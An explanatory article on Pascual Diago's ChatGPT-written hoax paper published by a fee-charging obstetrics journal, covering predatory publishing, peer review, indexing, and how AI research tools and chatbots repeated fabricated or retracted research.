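# Pascual Diago's ChatGPT-written hoax paper and what it shows about journals that publish without review

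## How journals that charge authors work, and what makes one predatory

In November 2025 the *Clinical Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology*, an online journal that charges its authors, published a nonsensical paper about the effect of mathematics teaching on childbirth. Pascual Diago, who researches mathematics teaching at the University of Valencia, had ChatGPT write the paper and submitted it under a false name after the journal emailed him an invitation. The journal billed him $2,949, which he never paid. He described the hoax in January 2026 in *Forget pickles and ice cream*, a guest post on Retraction Watch, a blog about withdrawn research.

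Researchers call this kind of submission a sting, meaning a deliberately worthless paper sent under false pretences to test whether a journal reviews what it publishes. To judge the result, readers need to know what a journal normally does with a paper before publishing it.

### From submission to publication

A researcher submits a manuscript to one journal, usually through its website. An editor then screens it, which should stop papers that fall outside the journal's subject, copy other people's text or make no sense. Screening takes little work, since the editor only has to read the manuscript and run it through software that compares it with published work. *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), lets editors reject a paper without sending it to outside experts, overrule reviewers in either direction,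 and turn a paper away even after acceptance if doubts arise about its integrity. Many medical journals say they follow the ICMJE's guidance.

Papers that pass the screening go to peer review, in which independent specialists check the manuscript before the journal decides whether to publish it. The reviewers look for problems that an editor may not know enough to spot, such as a method that cannot answer the question or a conclusion that the data do not support. They seldom repeat the work, so a careful fraud can get past them, and ICMJE admits that people still argue about how much peer review achieves. The authors then revise the paper in response to the reviews. This should fix the faults that can be fixed, provided that someone compares the new version with the old one. The editor makes the final decision.

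The *International Journal of Women's Health* received Tang and Zhao's *Research Progress and Clinical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on 30 May 2025, checked it for plagiarism, obtained comments from two reviewers and accepted it on 7 September, a hundred days later. It also named the editor who approved the article. In December the journal retracted the article after an outside reader questioned the accuracy of a reference. A journal can therefore report all the usual steps and still publish something it has to retract, so a single bad paper is not enough to show whether a journal skips review or its reviewers missed something.

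When a journal publishes a paper, it normally registers a DOI, a permanent identifier for a published item. Crossref's *How do I spot a fake "DOI"?* (2025) explains that the publisher sends a registration agency the title, authors, date and web address, and the DOI then leads readers to the item's current location. Crossref, one of twelve such agencies, does not assess the papers, and it warned in *Myth busting in Mumbai* that a DOI is not evidence of quality or peer review.

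Crossref also checks publishers only lightly. Its staff check whether an applicant meets broad membership criteria, is under sanctions, has misstated its location or has lost a membership before. According to Crossref's *ISR part two*, 2,322 members joined in the year before October 2022 and the agency declined 39 applications, 34 of them effectively from a single organisation it had already expelled. Crossref keeps membership open deliberately, arguing that new publishers cannot learn good practice from outside and that public records make bad practice easier to spot. Its draft rules require members to state author fees openly, but allow them to skip peer review as long as they do not claim to do it.

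Indexing comes last. An index is a searchable database of scholarly papers, and most readers use one to find papers they did not already know about. Web of Science selects the journals it covers. Google Scholar and OpenAlex use software to gather records on a much larger scale, with far less judgement of the journals, so a paper's presence in either shows little more than that the software found it.

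### Who pays, and when

Libraries used to cover most of the cost of publishing journals through subscriptions. Open-access journals let anyone read for free, and many cover their costs with an article processing charge (APC), the fee an author pays a journal to publish a paper. A university or research funder often supplies the money. The charge is usually due when the journal accepts the paper, and a rejected paper brings in nothing.

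The obstetrics journal wanted $2,949 from Diago. At that fee, a journal with 100 submissions earns $88,470 if it accepts 30 of them and $294,900 if it accepts them all, and a journal that accepts everything can also skip finding reviewers. Jeffrey Beall, a librarian who spent years cataloguing predatory journals at the University of Colorado Denver, wrote in *What I learned from predatory publishers* (2017) that "rejecting a paper means rejecting revenue". He had argued in *Predatory publishers are corrupting open access* (2012) that a publisher loses a powerful reason to keep standards up once authors replace libraries as its customers.

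Many journals that charge APCs review papers properly. A journal needs a good reputation to keep attracting good papers, and ICMJE tells editors to keep commercial interests out of their decisions. Even Beall, who thought every fee-charging journal had a conflict of interest, granted that some open-access journals behave ethically. The librarians Berger and Cirasella (2015) go further in *Beyond Beall's List*, arguing that charging a fee is not a sign that a publisher is predatory and that many subscription journals also charge authors, sometimes by the page.

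Most open-access journals charge authors nothing. Walt Crawford counts the journals in the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), a vetted list. His preliminary figures, published in May 2026 in *Gold/Diamond Open Access 2026*, show about 8,100 journals with fees and 14,300 (64%) without. The share without fees has hardly changed since January 2015, when Berger and Cirasella put it at 63%.

### What makes a journal predatory

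A predatory journal charges authors, or tries to, but provides little or none of the review and editing it advertises. The false advertising matters as much as the fee. A website that charged to post papers and admitted that nobody had reviewed them might be a poor place to publish, but it would not be deceiving anyone.

Beall, a librarian, coined the term around 2010. In 2008 and 2009 he had started getting emails asking him to write for new library-science journals he had never heard of, which he printed and organised into a list. He kept the list on a blog from January 2012, and some universities used it as an official blacklist. He took it down in January 2017, under pressure from his employer and, he writes, in fear for his job. Anonymous successors maintain a version of it.

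By then there were many competing definitions of what belonged on such a list. In April 2019, 43 people from ten countries, including publishers, funders, researchers and patients, met in Ottawa to agree on one. *Predatory journals* (Grudniewicz, Moher, Cobey and 32 co-authors, 2019), published in *Nature*, defines predatory journals and publishers as those that "prioritize self-interest at the expense of scholarship". They give false or misleading information, depart from good editorial practice, lack transparency, or solicit papers aggressively and indiscriminately. The definition joins these features with "and/or", so a journal need not show all of them.

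The Ottawa group left peer review out of its definition of a predatory journal. Its members agreed that such journals often neglect review, but they saw no way to assess it from outside while so many legitimate journals keep their reviewers' reports private. They left out intent to deceive for a similar reason. ICMJE instead put review at the centre of its description of "pseudo-journals", which accept almost everything, claim a peer review that they do not carry out, and often mention the fee only after acceptance. This comes closer to what is wrong with such journals, but it is much harder to check from outside, which is the main reason people resort to stings.

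Unless they submit a paper, authors can only judge whether a journal is predatory by outward signs. The most familiar is mass email. Diago, a specialist in mathematics teaching, received an invitation signed Henry Jackson that asked him to confirm within 24 hours that he would contribute to an obstetrics journal. Very fast acceptance is a stronger sign, because real review takes time. In *Predatory publication of AI-generated research papers*, Burgiss, Tatum and colleagues (2024) count acceptance in less than a week, or without any request for changes, as a symptom of poor review.

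Undisclosed fees do more direct harm. Beall described authors who learned of the charge, typically $1,800 in 2012, only after acceptance. By then they had often signed away their copyright and felt unable to take the paper elsewhere. Predatory journals also often have editors nobody can trace, and some list real academics who never agreed to serve.

Grudniewicz and colleagues caution that legitimate journals also solicit papers, that an honest journal without money may have a shabby website, and that a new one cannot enter the DOAJ in its first year. Berger and Cirasella, working from Beall's criteria, say that unsolicited email and promises of rapid publication suggest low quality but don't prove fraud. They give more weight to fake editors, unclear fees and false claims about indexing. Reassuring signs can also mislead. ICMJE used to list journals that said they followed its recommendations,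 but it dropped the list in 2025 because many of them did not.

### The quarrel over lists, and over the word

An honest journal with no money can look a lot like a dishonest one, which is the basis of most objections to lists of predatory journals. Berger and Cirasella cite three writers who found Beall biased against publishers in poorer countries, and add that imperfect English or a mostly non-Western editorial board does not make a journal predatory. Critics also complained that Beall relied too much on his own judgement. Koerber, Starkey and colleagues (2023) recount in *The Predatory Paradox* that when he added the publisher Frontiers in October 2015, a Frontiers associate editor replied that the list rested on intuition instead of solid data.

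Later lists have not fixed the lack of transparency. *Predatory publishing lists* (Kakamad, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) compared ten of them and found that six gave no specific criteria for inclusion, and eight (nine, in one of the review's tables) did not properly document how a journal could be removed. Four drew mainly on Beall's. Some of the review's authors belong to the Kscien Organization, which runs one of the ten lists, and the review's stated method excluded lists without detailed criteria, which should have removed most of the sample. Still, anyone can check whether a list publishes its criteria, so this part of the complaint seems sound.

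Daniel Acuña, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder who builds software to flag such journals, told Lius, in *AI Helps Flag Potentially Problematic Journals for the First Time*, that he prefers "questionable" to "predatory", which he finds a little too strong. "Predatory" also implies that authors are victims, though some know what they are paying for. Part of the Ottawa group wanted a term that allowed for this. The group considered "dark", "deceptive" and "illegitimate", but kept "predatory" because people already recognised it. The Journalist's Resource reports that some scholars would also apply the word to large established publishers that collect high fees from authors on top of library subscriptions. In *The Predation Index*, Hinze, Stockemer and Reidy (2025) try to replace the yes-or-no label with a ten-item scale of how predatory a journal is, though they accept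 that two people may score the same journal differently.

Beall saw much of the criticism as self-interest. He writes that publishers who assessed themselves against his published criteria always found that they met none of them, and that some sent mass complaints to officials at his university. He also thought that lists of approved journals, which many of his critics preferred, had a worse flaw: predatory journals get onto them, and dishonest authors then seek out the easiest journal on the list to get full credit. He had a point about approved lists, since even Berger and Cirasella, who lean towards them, concede that an association of open-access publishers admitted some members that it later had to reject.

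Clark and Smith (2015), who both held posts at a research centre in Dhaka, argued in the *BMJ* that the main victims of predatory journals are researchers and institutions in low- and middle-income countries. If they are right, those researchers have the most to gain from a reliable warning. But an honest journal wrongly listed as predatory still needs to know why it was listed and how to appeal.

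Cabells, an American company that has sold a list of predatory journals since 2017, offers some of that. It publishes its criteria and lets each journal appeal once a year, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2017). The librarian Rick Anderson reviewed the list again for The Scholarly Kitchen (2019) and found that it gave a reason for every listing and graded violations from severe, such as editors who do not exist, to minor, such as a missing street address. He judged the revised criteria less likely to lump poor but honest journals with frauds, though he had to ask the company where to find its appeals policy. Anderson disclosed that he had earlier done a few hours of paid consulting for Cabells. The list also requires a subscription that, according to Kakamad and colleagues, individual researchers cannot buy, so an author whose university does not subscribe cannot use it to check a journal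 before submitting a paper.

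## What Diago did and how the journal responded

Diago had reason to distrust the *Clinical Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology*. He was getting about ten emails a day from obscure journals that wanted his work, according to an El País report excerpted in Briefly's *The prime numbers of pregnant women*, and this journal's subject had nothing to do with his own. He answered to see what the people behind such emails would do with a nonsensical paper. Nearly everything known about the exchange comes from his account for Retraction Watch and from the journal's emails, several of which he released with that account.

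### From the invitation to a full manuscript

Diago received the invitation, signed by Henry Jackson, on 11 August 2025. The email opened with "Hi Dear Doctor", had Diago's email address in the subject line, and praised his work without naming any of it. Jackson requested a paper on Diago's "current research interest" by 7 November, though authors could ask for more time. A stray note after the journal's name, "The related journal can be chosen", suggests that the sender used one template for several journals. The journal's name was the only thing in the email related to obstetrics.

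Jackson wrote again on 27 October, from a different address, to complain that Diago had not replied. The journal first answered Diago on 29 October, so he probably accepted the offer within two days of the reminder. At this stage he sent only a title and an abstract, which ChatGPT had written. He addressed them to Jackson, although the journal's website listed nobody by that name.

Amelia Sandra of the editorial office, who was also not listed on the website, replied asking for the full article so that she could forward it to the "quality department" for evaluation. Diago does not mention her asking any questions about the abstract.

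He went back to ChatGPT, asked for an absurd article to match the abstract, and submitted the result on 3 November as "Pascual Chiago". He did not want to benefit from the paper or have it among his real publications. He kept the false name close to his own because he had to write from his university account, so the journal received a manuscript by Chiago from an email address that contained the name Diago. He told the Basque science magazine Elhuyar, in *Publishing has become dangerous*, that he also gave Chiago an invented job as a professor in the "Department of Didactics of Mathematics and Obstetrics".

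### What was in the paper

*Obstetric Paradoxes and Didactic Equations: The Impact of Mathematical Teaching on Childbirth and Beyond* is six pages long. Its abstract introduces a new discipline, "Gyneco-Obstetric Algebraic Didactics", or GOAD, in which teachers explain mathematics through metaphors from obstetrics. The supposed subjects are women in the last three months of pregnancy and first-year mathematics students.

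According to the paper, explaining non-Euclidean spaces (geometries in which the usual rules about parallel lines fail) through a backward tilt of the pelvis improves calculus scores and cuts birth anxiety by 13.7%. It also claims that adding the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, to the charts used to track labour induces a "spontaneous appreciation for abstract algebra and mild cravings for prime numbers". The abstract ends by recommending further research on "cesarean matrices and post-partum group theory".

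The abstract also applies an "Ovary-Function Theorem" and a "Cervix-Dilation Equation". The Retraction Watch version omits the equation, but The Scientist's *Pregnancy Cravings for Prime Numbers* reprints it as D = √πr2. If the square root covers everything after it and the 2 is an exponent, D is the side of a square with the same area as a circle of radius r. Midwives and doctors measure dilation as the width of the opening, which is twice the radius. At full dilation, 10 centimetres, the equation would give about 8.9. If the root covers only π, D is an area, about 44 square centimetres at full dilation.

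The cravings for prime numbers should have been enough for any reader to reject the paper without doing that sum, even one without training in medicine or mathematics. It is also unclear who took the calculus test, since by the end of the abstract the subjects have become "pregnant mathematicians and aspiring gynecologists". The 13.7% figure is given to a decimal place without an anxiety scale or a comparison group. An obstetrician would presumably also have asked which ethics committee had approved an experiment on women about to give birth.

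The full text contained more warning signs. Diago says he deliberately included graphs that explained nothing, entirely implausible results and conclusions nobody could believe. The reference list cited journals that do not exist and authors called Sneakydez, Trickón, Sneakarez, Hoodvez and Cheatillo, most of them English words for dishonesty with Spanish-sounding endings. These surnames were meant to be noticed, whereas a false citation with an ordinary surname is hard to spot without looking it up.

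A plagiarism checker would have been less help because ChatGPT had written new text, so someone at the journal had to read the paper to catch the hoax. Staff had several chances to do so. Sandra had the abstract five days before the full paper arrived, and the journal later handled a review, a revised version and a typeset proof.

### Nine days to acceptance

Minutes after Diago submitted the paper, Sandra told him she had forwarded it to the journal's "professional review team". He assumed the experiment would end there.

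On 12 November he received an email from Susan Lee (2025), who signed as "Peer review assistant" and whom the website did not list either. Lee called her message a final reminder about the revised paper. She accused him of consistently failing to respond, wrote that the editorial office had fulfilled all its duties, and told him to complete the process by "clearing the due invoice without further delay". She gave him 24 hours to explain in writing any genuine reason for the delay, and said she would otherwise escalate the matter to "the department". She did not say which department, and a university employee could easily have read this as a threat to contact his employer.

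Diago said nobody had yet sent him an invoice or any review comments, so he had nothing to revise. The comments may have gone only to an address in Chiago's name at the same university, since the journal wrote to both that address and Diago's real one when it chased payment a week later. But that would not explain why Lee was pressing for payment before Diago had returned a revision for the editor to accept. She also claimed to have allowed "ample time and multiple reminders", although the journal had had the full manuscript for only nine days.

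Diago then received the review comments in six identical emails, with the verdict "ACCEPTED WITH MINOR MODIFICATIONS". The reviewer called the manuscript "fairly written and interesting" and commended the author's hard work, compliments that would suit almost any paper, and none of the comments Diago quotes mentions the pregnant mathematicians.

Some of the requested changes made little sense to Diago. The reviewer wanted him to cite articles from the *Journal of Molecular Liquids* and *Spectrochimica Acta*, which publish chemistry and spectroscopy. A reader commented under his post that all four recommended articles had an author in common. Reviewers sometimes use reviews to collect citations for themselves or someone else, but the reader said it was too early to conclude that this author was involved. Another reader checked the references in several recent papers from the same journal and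 found plausible articles on obstetrics and gynaecology, so the demand may have been unusual even there. Neither comment shows who wrote the review or whether that person had read the manuscript.

Diago sent the file back five minutes later with random passages highlighted in yellow and the text unchanged. He added the citations the reviewer had asked for to the reference list without checking that they existed, and invented more authors and titles. The new authors included "Me-Lo, I." and "Nvent, O.", which together sound like the Spanish *me lo invento*, "I'm making it up". El País counted four references to this invented name in the published paper.

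Sneakydez and the other joke surnames were in the manuscript sent for review on 3 November, so a reviewer could have caught them. "Me-Lo" and "Nvent" appeared only in the revision, after the review was over, so catching them was up to whoever compared the new version with the old. An editor who made that comparison would also have seen that the yellow passages were unchanged. Diago received the final acceptance in less than an hour.

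The process took nine days and included a round of revision, so it would have shown neither of the warning signs that Burgiss, Tatum and colleagues look for. An outsider could mistake it for a quick but real review, because only the correspondence shows how little the revision involved.

### The invoice, the receipt and publication

Shortly after accepting the paper, the journal sent Diago an invoice for $2,949, payable within two or three days. He did not intend to pay it. On 18 November he received an email signed by Robbie Williams (2025) and marked as a first reminder in the subject line. It began with "I desire the best for your well-being", then addressed the remaining balance and the approval of the final proof. Williams attached the invoice and a copy of the article.

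The journal's debt collector had the same name as a British pop star, so Diago worked references to the singer's songs into an angry email reply. He attached an AI-generated receipt from the "CheatBank of Spain". He later conceded that the fake receipt was perhaps excessive, but thought it poetic justice. He has not written to the journal since.

A few days later, after telling a colleague the story, he discovered that the journal had published the article on its website with a DOI. This surprised him because he had assumed the journal would not publish it unless he paid. He does not mention approving the proof.

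The journal published the paper without receiving any money from Diago, but it is unclear whether anyone there knew that at the time. Someone may have taken the receipt as proof of a real payment and released the paper because of it. Williams kept asking for the money every five or six days, which suggests otherwise, but an automatic mailing system would have sent the same reminders.

Publishing first could also make commercial sense. Typesetting a short article and putting it online costs little, and an author whose paper is already out can hardly offer it to another journal. The emails were still coming when Diago posted an update under his account on 18 March 2026. In one from two days earlier, the sender cited ethical guidelines and told him that he "should publish it anywhere without withdrawal of your manuscript". The sender presumably left out a "not" and meant that Diago could not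 publish the paper elsewhere until the journal had withdrawn it.

Carelessness may explain as much as calculation, though. A reader of Retraction Watch found that the next article in the same issue, an obstetrics paper by different authors, carried the title of Diago's paper, *Obstetric Paradoxes and Didactic Equations*, in its recommended citation. The same title ran across the top of every page of the PDF. Apparently nobody at the journal had looked at the finished pages closely enough to notice before the article went online.

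### Who Diago is, and why he did it

Diago began in mathematics and took a doctorate in astrophysics. He told Elhuyar that he loved the work, but jobs were scarce in 2008 and 2009 and he did not want to move away for an opening at the Paris Observatory. Instead, he took a teaching job at a new private online university in the Valencia region. It gradually gave him more courses on how to teach mathematics, so he took a master's degree in mathematics education, and he joined the University of Valencia around 2015 or 2016. He researches the use of new technologies to teach mathematics there, and still reads astrophysics papers.

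Since the hoax, Diago has given several explanations for it. In his own account, he admits that he is not entirely sure what he intended. His first guess is a "vendetta" against the spam that academics receive every day. His second is that he wanted to demonstrate what training courses already teach, that predatory journals have no scientific rigour or ethical standards. He adds, "I don't think I needed AI to tell us that." He told El País that the paper fell somewhere between a joke and a denunciation.

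Diago also told Elhuyar that he had struggled to get a permanent post because of an unwritten rule about the date of an article, which he considered unfair. He eventually got the post, but said that he "was left with the thorn". This older grievance was about how universities count publications and was unrelated to the obstetrics spammer. He also criticised the pressure on academics to publish.

The two motives Diago gives in his account fit what he did reasonably well. If he had only wanted revenge, he could have stopped once the journal had wasted its time on him, and he didn't need the song titles or the CheatBank just to test the journal. By 18 November he had his answer about the review, and he did most of the rest for fun.

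### How the story spread, and where the accounts differ

Retraction Watch published Diago's account on 30 January 2026. The next day, the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy ran long extracts from it in *I Published a Fake Paper on Pregnancy Cravings for Prime Numbers* (2026), with a link to an archived copy of the paper in case the journal took the original down. The blog briefly credited the Retraction Watch post to "Pascual Chiago", the paper's invented author, instead of Diago.

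Accounts differ on the number of participants. Diago's gives no figure, while El País reported experiments on 60 pregnant women and their fetuses. WHSLA's *Entertaining Read* (2026), posted on 2 February on a blog for health-science librarians in Wisconsin, quoted a summary by Elicit, an AI research tool that had picked up the paper. That summary listed 120 participants, 60 of them pregnant mathematicians and 60 gynaecology students. The two figures are compatible if El País counted only the pregnant participants. All the participants were fictional, so the correct figure is whichever one ChatGPT wrote in the paper.

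Other discrepancies are about what happened. El País dates Diago's attempt to November, when he sent the full manuscript, but he had sent the abstract in October. In the Elhuyar interview, he recalls that the journal accepted the abstract and then asked for the article. But Sandra promised only an evaluation in her email, as he quotes it, and the emails are more reliable here than his recollection. WHSLA called the invitation a "phishing email", a term that usually means an attempt to steal passwords or bank details, but Jackson asked for a manuscript.

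The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the hoax in its database of harms involving AI. The entry, *AI-Generated Fake Article Exposes Predatory Scientific Journal* (2026), dated 5 February, classes the hoax as an "AI Incident" on the grounds that ChatGPT's output led directly to the publication of fraudulent research. It also mentions a breach of intellectual property standards but does not identify whose property was involved. The entry's text is AI-generated, and the OECD states that the text does not represent its official views.

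ChatGPT saved Diago time, since El País reported that the six pages took him only a few minutes. But he had asked for an absurd paper and got one, and he could have written a worse one by hand. The journal accepted the paper because nobody stopped it. The OECD entry calls the journal predatory but emphasizes the software much more.

### The publisher

Diago names the journal but not its publisher. A reader commented that the publisher was Heighten Science Publications Inc. and that it had been on Beall's list at least nine or ten years earlier. Email addresses in the correspondence support this identification, since Lee's contained "hspi" and Williams's contained "hspc", which both fit the company's initials. Jackson's two addresses don't contain the company's name or initials, so an outside firm may have sent the invitations, though the editorial office followed up on Diago's reply to Jackson.

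Neither Diago's account nor the later coverage includes a statement from Heighten or reports a retraction. The OECD entry described the article as still published in early February, and Diago's March update mentions more requests for payment but no withdrawal.

Meanwhile, other organisers and editors had taken an interest in the author. In January the manager of a forthcoming gynaecology conference wrote that the paper "was identified as pertinent to themes under consideration". In March, on the day the journal sent its advice about ethical guidelines, two more obstetrics journals invited Dr Pascual Chiago to help complete their next issues.

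## Where the paper went after publication

The hoax paper was Pascual Chiago's only publication, so the conference manager and the two journals that wrote to him in early 2026 must have got his name from it or from someone who had dealt with it. By then the paper was also in scholarly databases and at least one AI research tool.

By early February 2026, OpenAlex had listed Diago's paper and Elicit had summarised it. Neither shows that anyone was fooled, because a database can list a worthless paper without anyone reading it, and an AI tool can summarise it for a user who knows it is a joke. Someone believing the paper or relying on it would be more serious, but there is no documented case of anyone being fooled by it.

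### From the DOI to the databases

The agency that registers a DOI shares the details it receives from the publisher. OpenAlex, a free database run by a non-profit organisation, collects new records automatically, mainly from Crossref, which is one of these agencies. It does not select journals or require them to apply, so the obstetrics journal's paper could be added without anyone at OpenAlex looking at it.

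A reader who commented under Diago's post on Retraction Watch found that OpenAlex had labelled the paper "diamond" open access, meaning it is free to read and cost its author nothing. The reader pointed out that this was true, since Diago never paid, but it is an odd label for a paper with a $2,949 invoice. OpenAlex's *Sources Overview* says the database gets journals' prices from the DOAJ and from manual curation, so it may have had no price for this journal.

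The record also listed two references, both to real articles unrelated to the paper's subject, pregnant mathematicians. The journal's reviewer had told Diago to cite them, so each gained a citation. The reader did not report seeing Sneakydez or Me-Lo in the record. OpenAlex links a paper to other works in its database, and invented works usually have no entry there. The record therefore looked more respectable than the paper, because most of the jokes in the reference list were missing.

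Someone who saw only the OpenAlex record could also wrongly assume that the paper was peer-reviewed. OpenAlex describes the source type "journal" as "peer-reviewed serials", but it assigns the type from a source's metadata and behaviour and says it does no independent vetting.

The misprint in the neighbouring article gave the hoax title another way to spread. The recommended citation on that article's page lists Abduljawad and five other authors with their own article's DOI, but gives Diago's title. Anyone who copied it would attribute *Obstetric Paradoxes and Didactic Equations* to obstetrics researchers who had nothing to do with it. Software that matches references by DOI should still find the right article, but a person reading the reference list would be misled.

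OpenAlex has no reason under its own rules to remove Diago's paper, because its policy in autumn 2026 was still to index predatory journals along with everything else. OpenAlex argues that there is no authoritative list of such journals, that people disagree about the definition, and that selective indexes leave out excellent work because it is not in English or comes from poorer countries. Keeping these journals also lets some universities use the data to study deceptive publishers. Users who want only vetted journals can filter for the roughly 23,000 in the DOAJ or about 36,000 on a list from Leiden University. In September 2026 OpenAlex added more lists, including the 5,200 journals currently in MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's selective index.

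This policy is sensible for a database whose users know what it contains, but it protects the public only if people who build other tools on the data turn on a filter.

The hoax could also be found through Google Scholar, according to WHSLA. Jutta Haider, who studies information at the University of Borås, told Civinini in *The Zombie Scientific Archive* that Google Scholar works well for people who already know their field, but that many of the students and members of the public who use it do not.

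### What Elicit made of it

The Elicit summary that WHSLA's librarians posted on 2 February presented the hoax as a real study that found "significant cognitive and emotional benefits" for pregnant mathematicians and gynaecology students. It described the 120 fictional participants as "demonstrating robust sample diversity".

Diago's abstract gives no number of participants, so Elicit had evidently processed more than the abstract. The company says its software can use the full text of open-access papers and falls back on the title and abstract when it cannot get the rest. Elicit therefore probably had the whole paper, including the implausible results and the joke surnames, and still produced a respectful summary.

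The librarians were not surprised, because Elicit uses OpenAlex as a source. But Elicit's 138 million papers also come from Semantic Scholar and PubMed, so the hoax's exact route is unclear. According to Elicit's help page, OpenAlex supplies daily updates for alerts, while Semantic Scholar and PubMed supply weekly updates for searches and reports. If this was already true in February, the hoax may have come through Semantic Scholar, a search engine that uses AI to help researchers find papers.

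The paper would not have been reviewed there either. *Empowerment Through Understanding AI Research Tools and the Data that Power Them* (Baird, Bilek and Savage, 2026) quotes Semantic Scholar's statement that it does not endorse the claims in the papers it lists and plays no part in editorial decisions. On its own page, Elicit says its tool focuses on peer-reviewed articles, conference proceedings, preprints and working papers, and does not mention screening for predatory journals.

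Some companies do filter out journals. Keenious, which makes a research tool that also uses OpenAlex data, says it excludes "document mills", its term for pay-to-publish outlets that accept papers without meaningful review. It identifies them by very low citation rates and an inconsistent range of subjects. This journal's range of subjects might not have looked inconsistent, since the reader who checked some of its other recent papers found plausible references to obstetrics research. A low citation rate might have identified it, but would also count against a legitimate journal that few people read.

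Simon Linacre of Cabells, which sells a list of predatory journals, told Civinini that AI cannot identify such journals, and that this matters more now that people are not reading the papers behind its answers. Cabells has a commercial interest in the first claim, and Keenious's policy suggests that software can exclude at least some of these journals. Linacre's point about reading is more convincing. A user who opened Diago's paper would see the problem in seconds, but people use summaries to avoid opening papers.

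### An eye disease invented for chatbots

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, had already tried something similar on purpose. She wanted to show her students where chatbots get their information, so she invented an eye condition, bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. In early 2024, her team published two blog posts about it and two preprints, which are papers shared online before peer review.

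The surviving text of *Bixonimania* (2024), a preprint under the names of Izgubljenovic, Thurberg, Deep and others, describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals". The funders include the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery". Less obvious clues include blue light with wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which run from green to red, and participants with skin types Q and Z on a scale that goes from I to VI. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser".

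Chatbots still described bixonimania as a real condition. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Osmanovic Thunström attributes this mainly to training data, the huge collections of web text developers use to build these models. But Copilot answered within weeks or months of the first posts, so it more likely found them by searching the web. A search for an invented word returns only what its inventor wrote, with nothing to contradict it.

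The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often. Neither account gives the number of questions the team asked or the share of answers that repeated the fiction. Some of the questions named bixonimania. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbot first brought up conjunctivitis and allergies, then asked whether she had been spending time at a screen. It eventually brought up bixonimania after she said yes and mentioned blue-light glasses.

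The invented disease also got into the medical literature. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 real patients with dark skin around the eyes at a hospital in India, cited one of the preprints and mentioned bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this mention in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, made chatbots treat the disease as more credible, though she offers no before-and-after figures. *Cureus* retracted the article in March 2026. The preprint server withdrew the paper by Izgubljenovic and colleagues on 10 April, nearly two years after posting it, because its content was fabricated.

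Bixonimania was more likely than Diago's paper to mislead people, because someone with sore, pink eyes has a reason to ask a chatbot what is wrong, but hardly anyone will ask about a craving for prime numbers.

### Tests with retracted papers

Researchers have tested more systematically for a related failure, in which AI systems don't notice that a journal has retracted a paper. In 2025 Mike Thelwall, an information scientist at the University of Sheffield, and colleagues asked ChatGPT to evaluate 217 articles that journals had retracted or that had attracted serious public concerns, submitting each one 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or concerns, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*.

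ChatGPT might have had information about the retractions without mentioning it, so Thelwall (2026) asked about retraction directly in the next test, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* Thelwall gave three models that had no internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed articles, all retracted before October 2023. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 29 of the retractions (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B identified 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19 (12%). All three missed the same 125 articles.

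Even correct answers often came with wrong explanations. Gemma 3 identified a famous superconductivity paper as retracted but gave data fabrication as the reason. The part of the official notice that Thelwall quotes does not mention data fabrication.

The wording of the question may have made the models look worse than they were. Thelwall instructed them to answer from the title and abstract, and many answered that the text contained no sign of a retraction, which was fair. False alarms were rare in a comparison set of 34,070 sound articles. With the full text, the models wrongly reported a retraction 55 times, although almost half of the full-text runs produced no usable answer.

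Thelwall also asked the models whether the articles in the comparison set contained clear errors in their methods. In each of the eight journals, Gemma 3 answered yes for at least 97% of the articles it gave an answer for. It might well have flagged Diago's paper too, but it flagged so many articles that its answers are useless for filtering out bad ones.

AI tools with web access can look up a retraction. Hammer (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools of this kind between June and September 2025, using ten of the most cited retracted papers and five recently retracted ones. For each paper, the testers asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles, a summary of the paper, whether a journal had retracted it, and why. The table shows for how many of the 15 papers each tool answered all five questions correctly, and how many papers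 appeared without a warning when the testers asked only about the topic.

| Tool | All five answers correct | Retracted paper included without warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The three lowest-scoring tools are the ones designed for research. Hammer suggests that several such tools rely on databases that are not updated often enough to catch retractions. The scoring was strict, since an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without saying it had been retracted counted as wrong.

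Elicit, which was not among the nine, did fairly well elsewhere. In June 2025 MIT Technology Review asked several research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. Elicit referred to five of the papers, Perplexity to 11 and Ai2 ScholarQA to 17, according to an excerpt on beSpacific. Tay found in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?* that Elicit's paper search could flag a well-publicised retraction.

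These tests provide only weak evidence that newer models do better. ChatGPT 5 handled two more of the 15 papers correctly than ChatGPT 4, and it included retracted papers in its overviews just as often. The tests did not cover the much stronger models released during 2026. A current list of retractions may help more than a better model, because a model can't work out from a paper's text whether a journal has retracted it.

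Even a complete list of retracted papers would not have flagged Diago's paper, since none of the coverage reports a retraction.

### Whether anyone believed it

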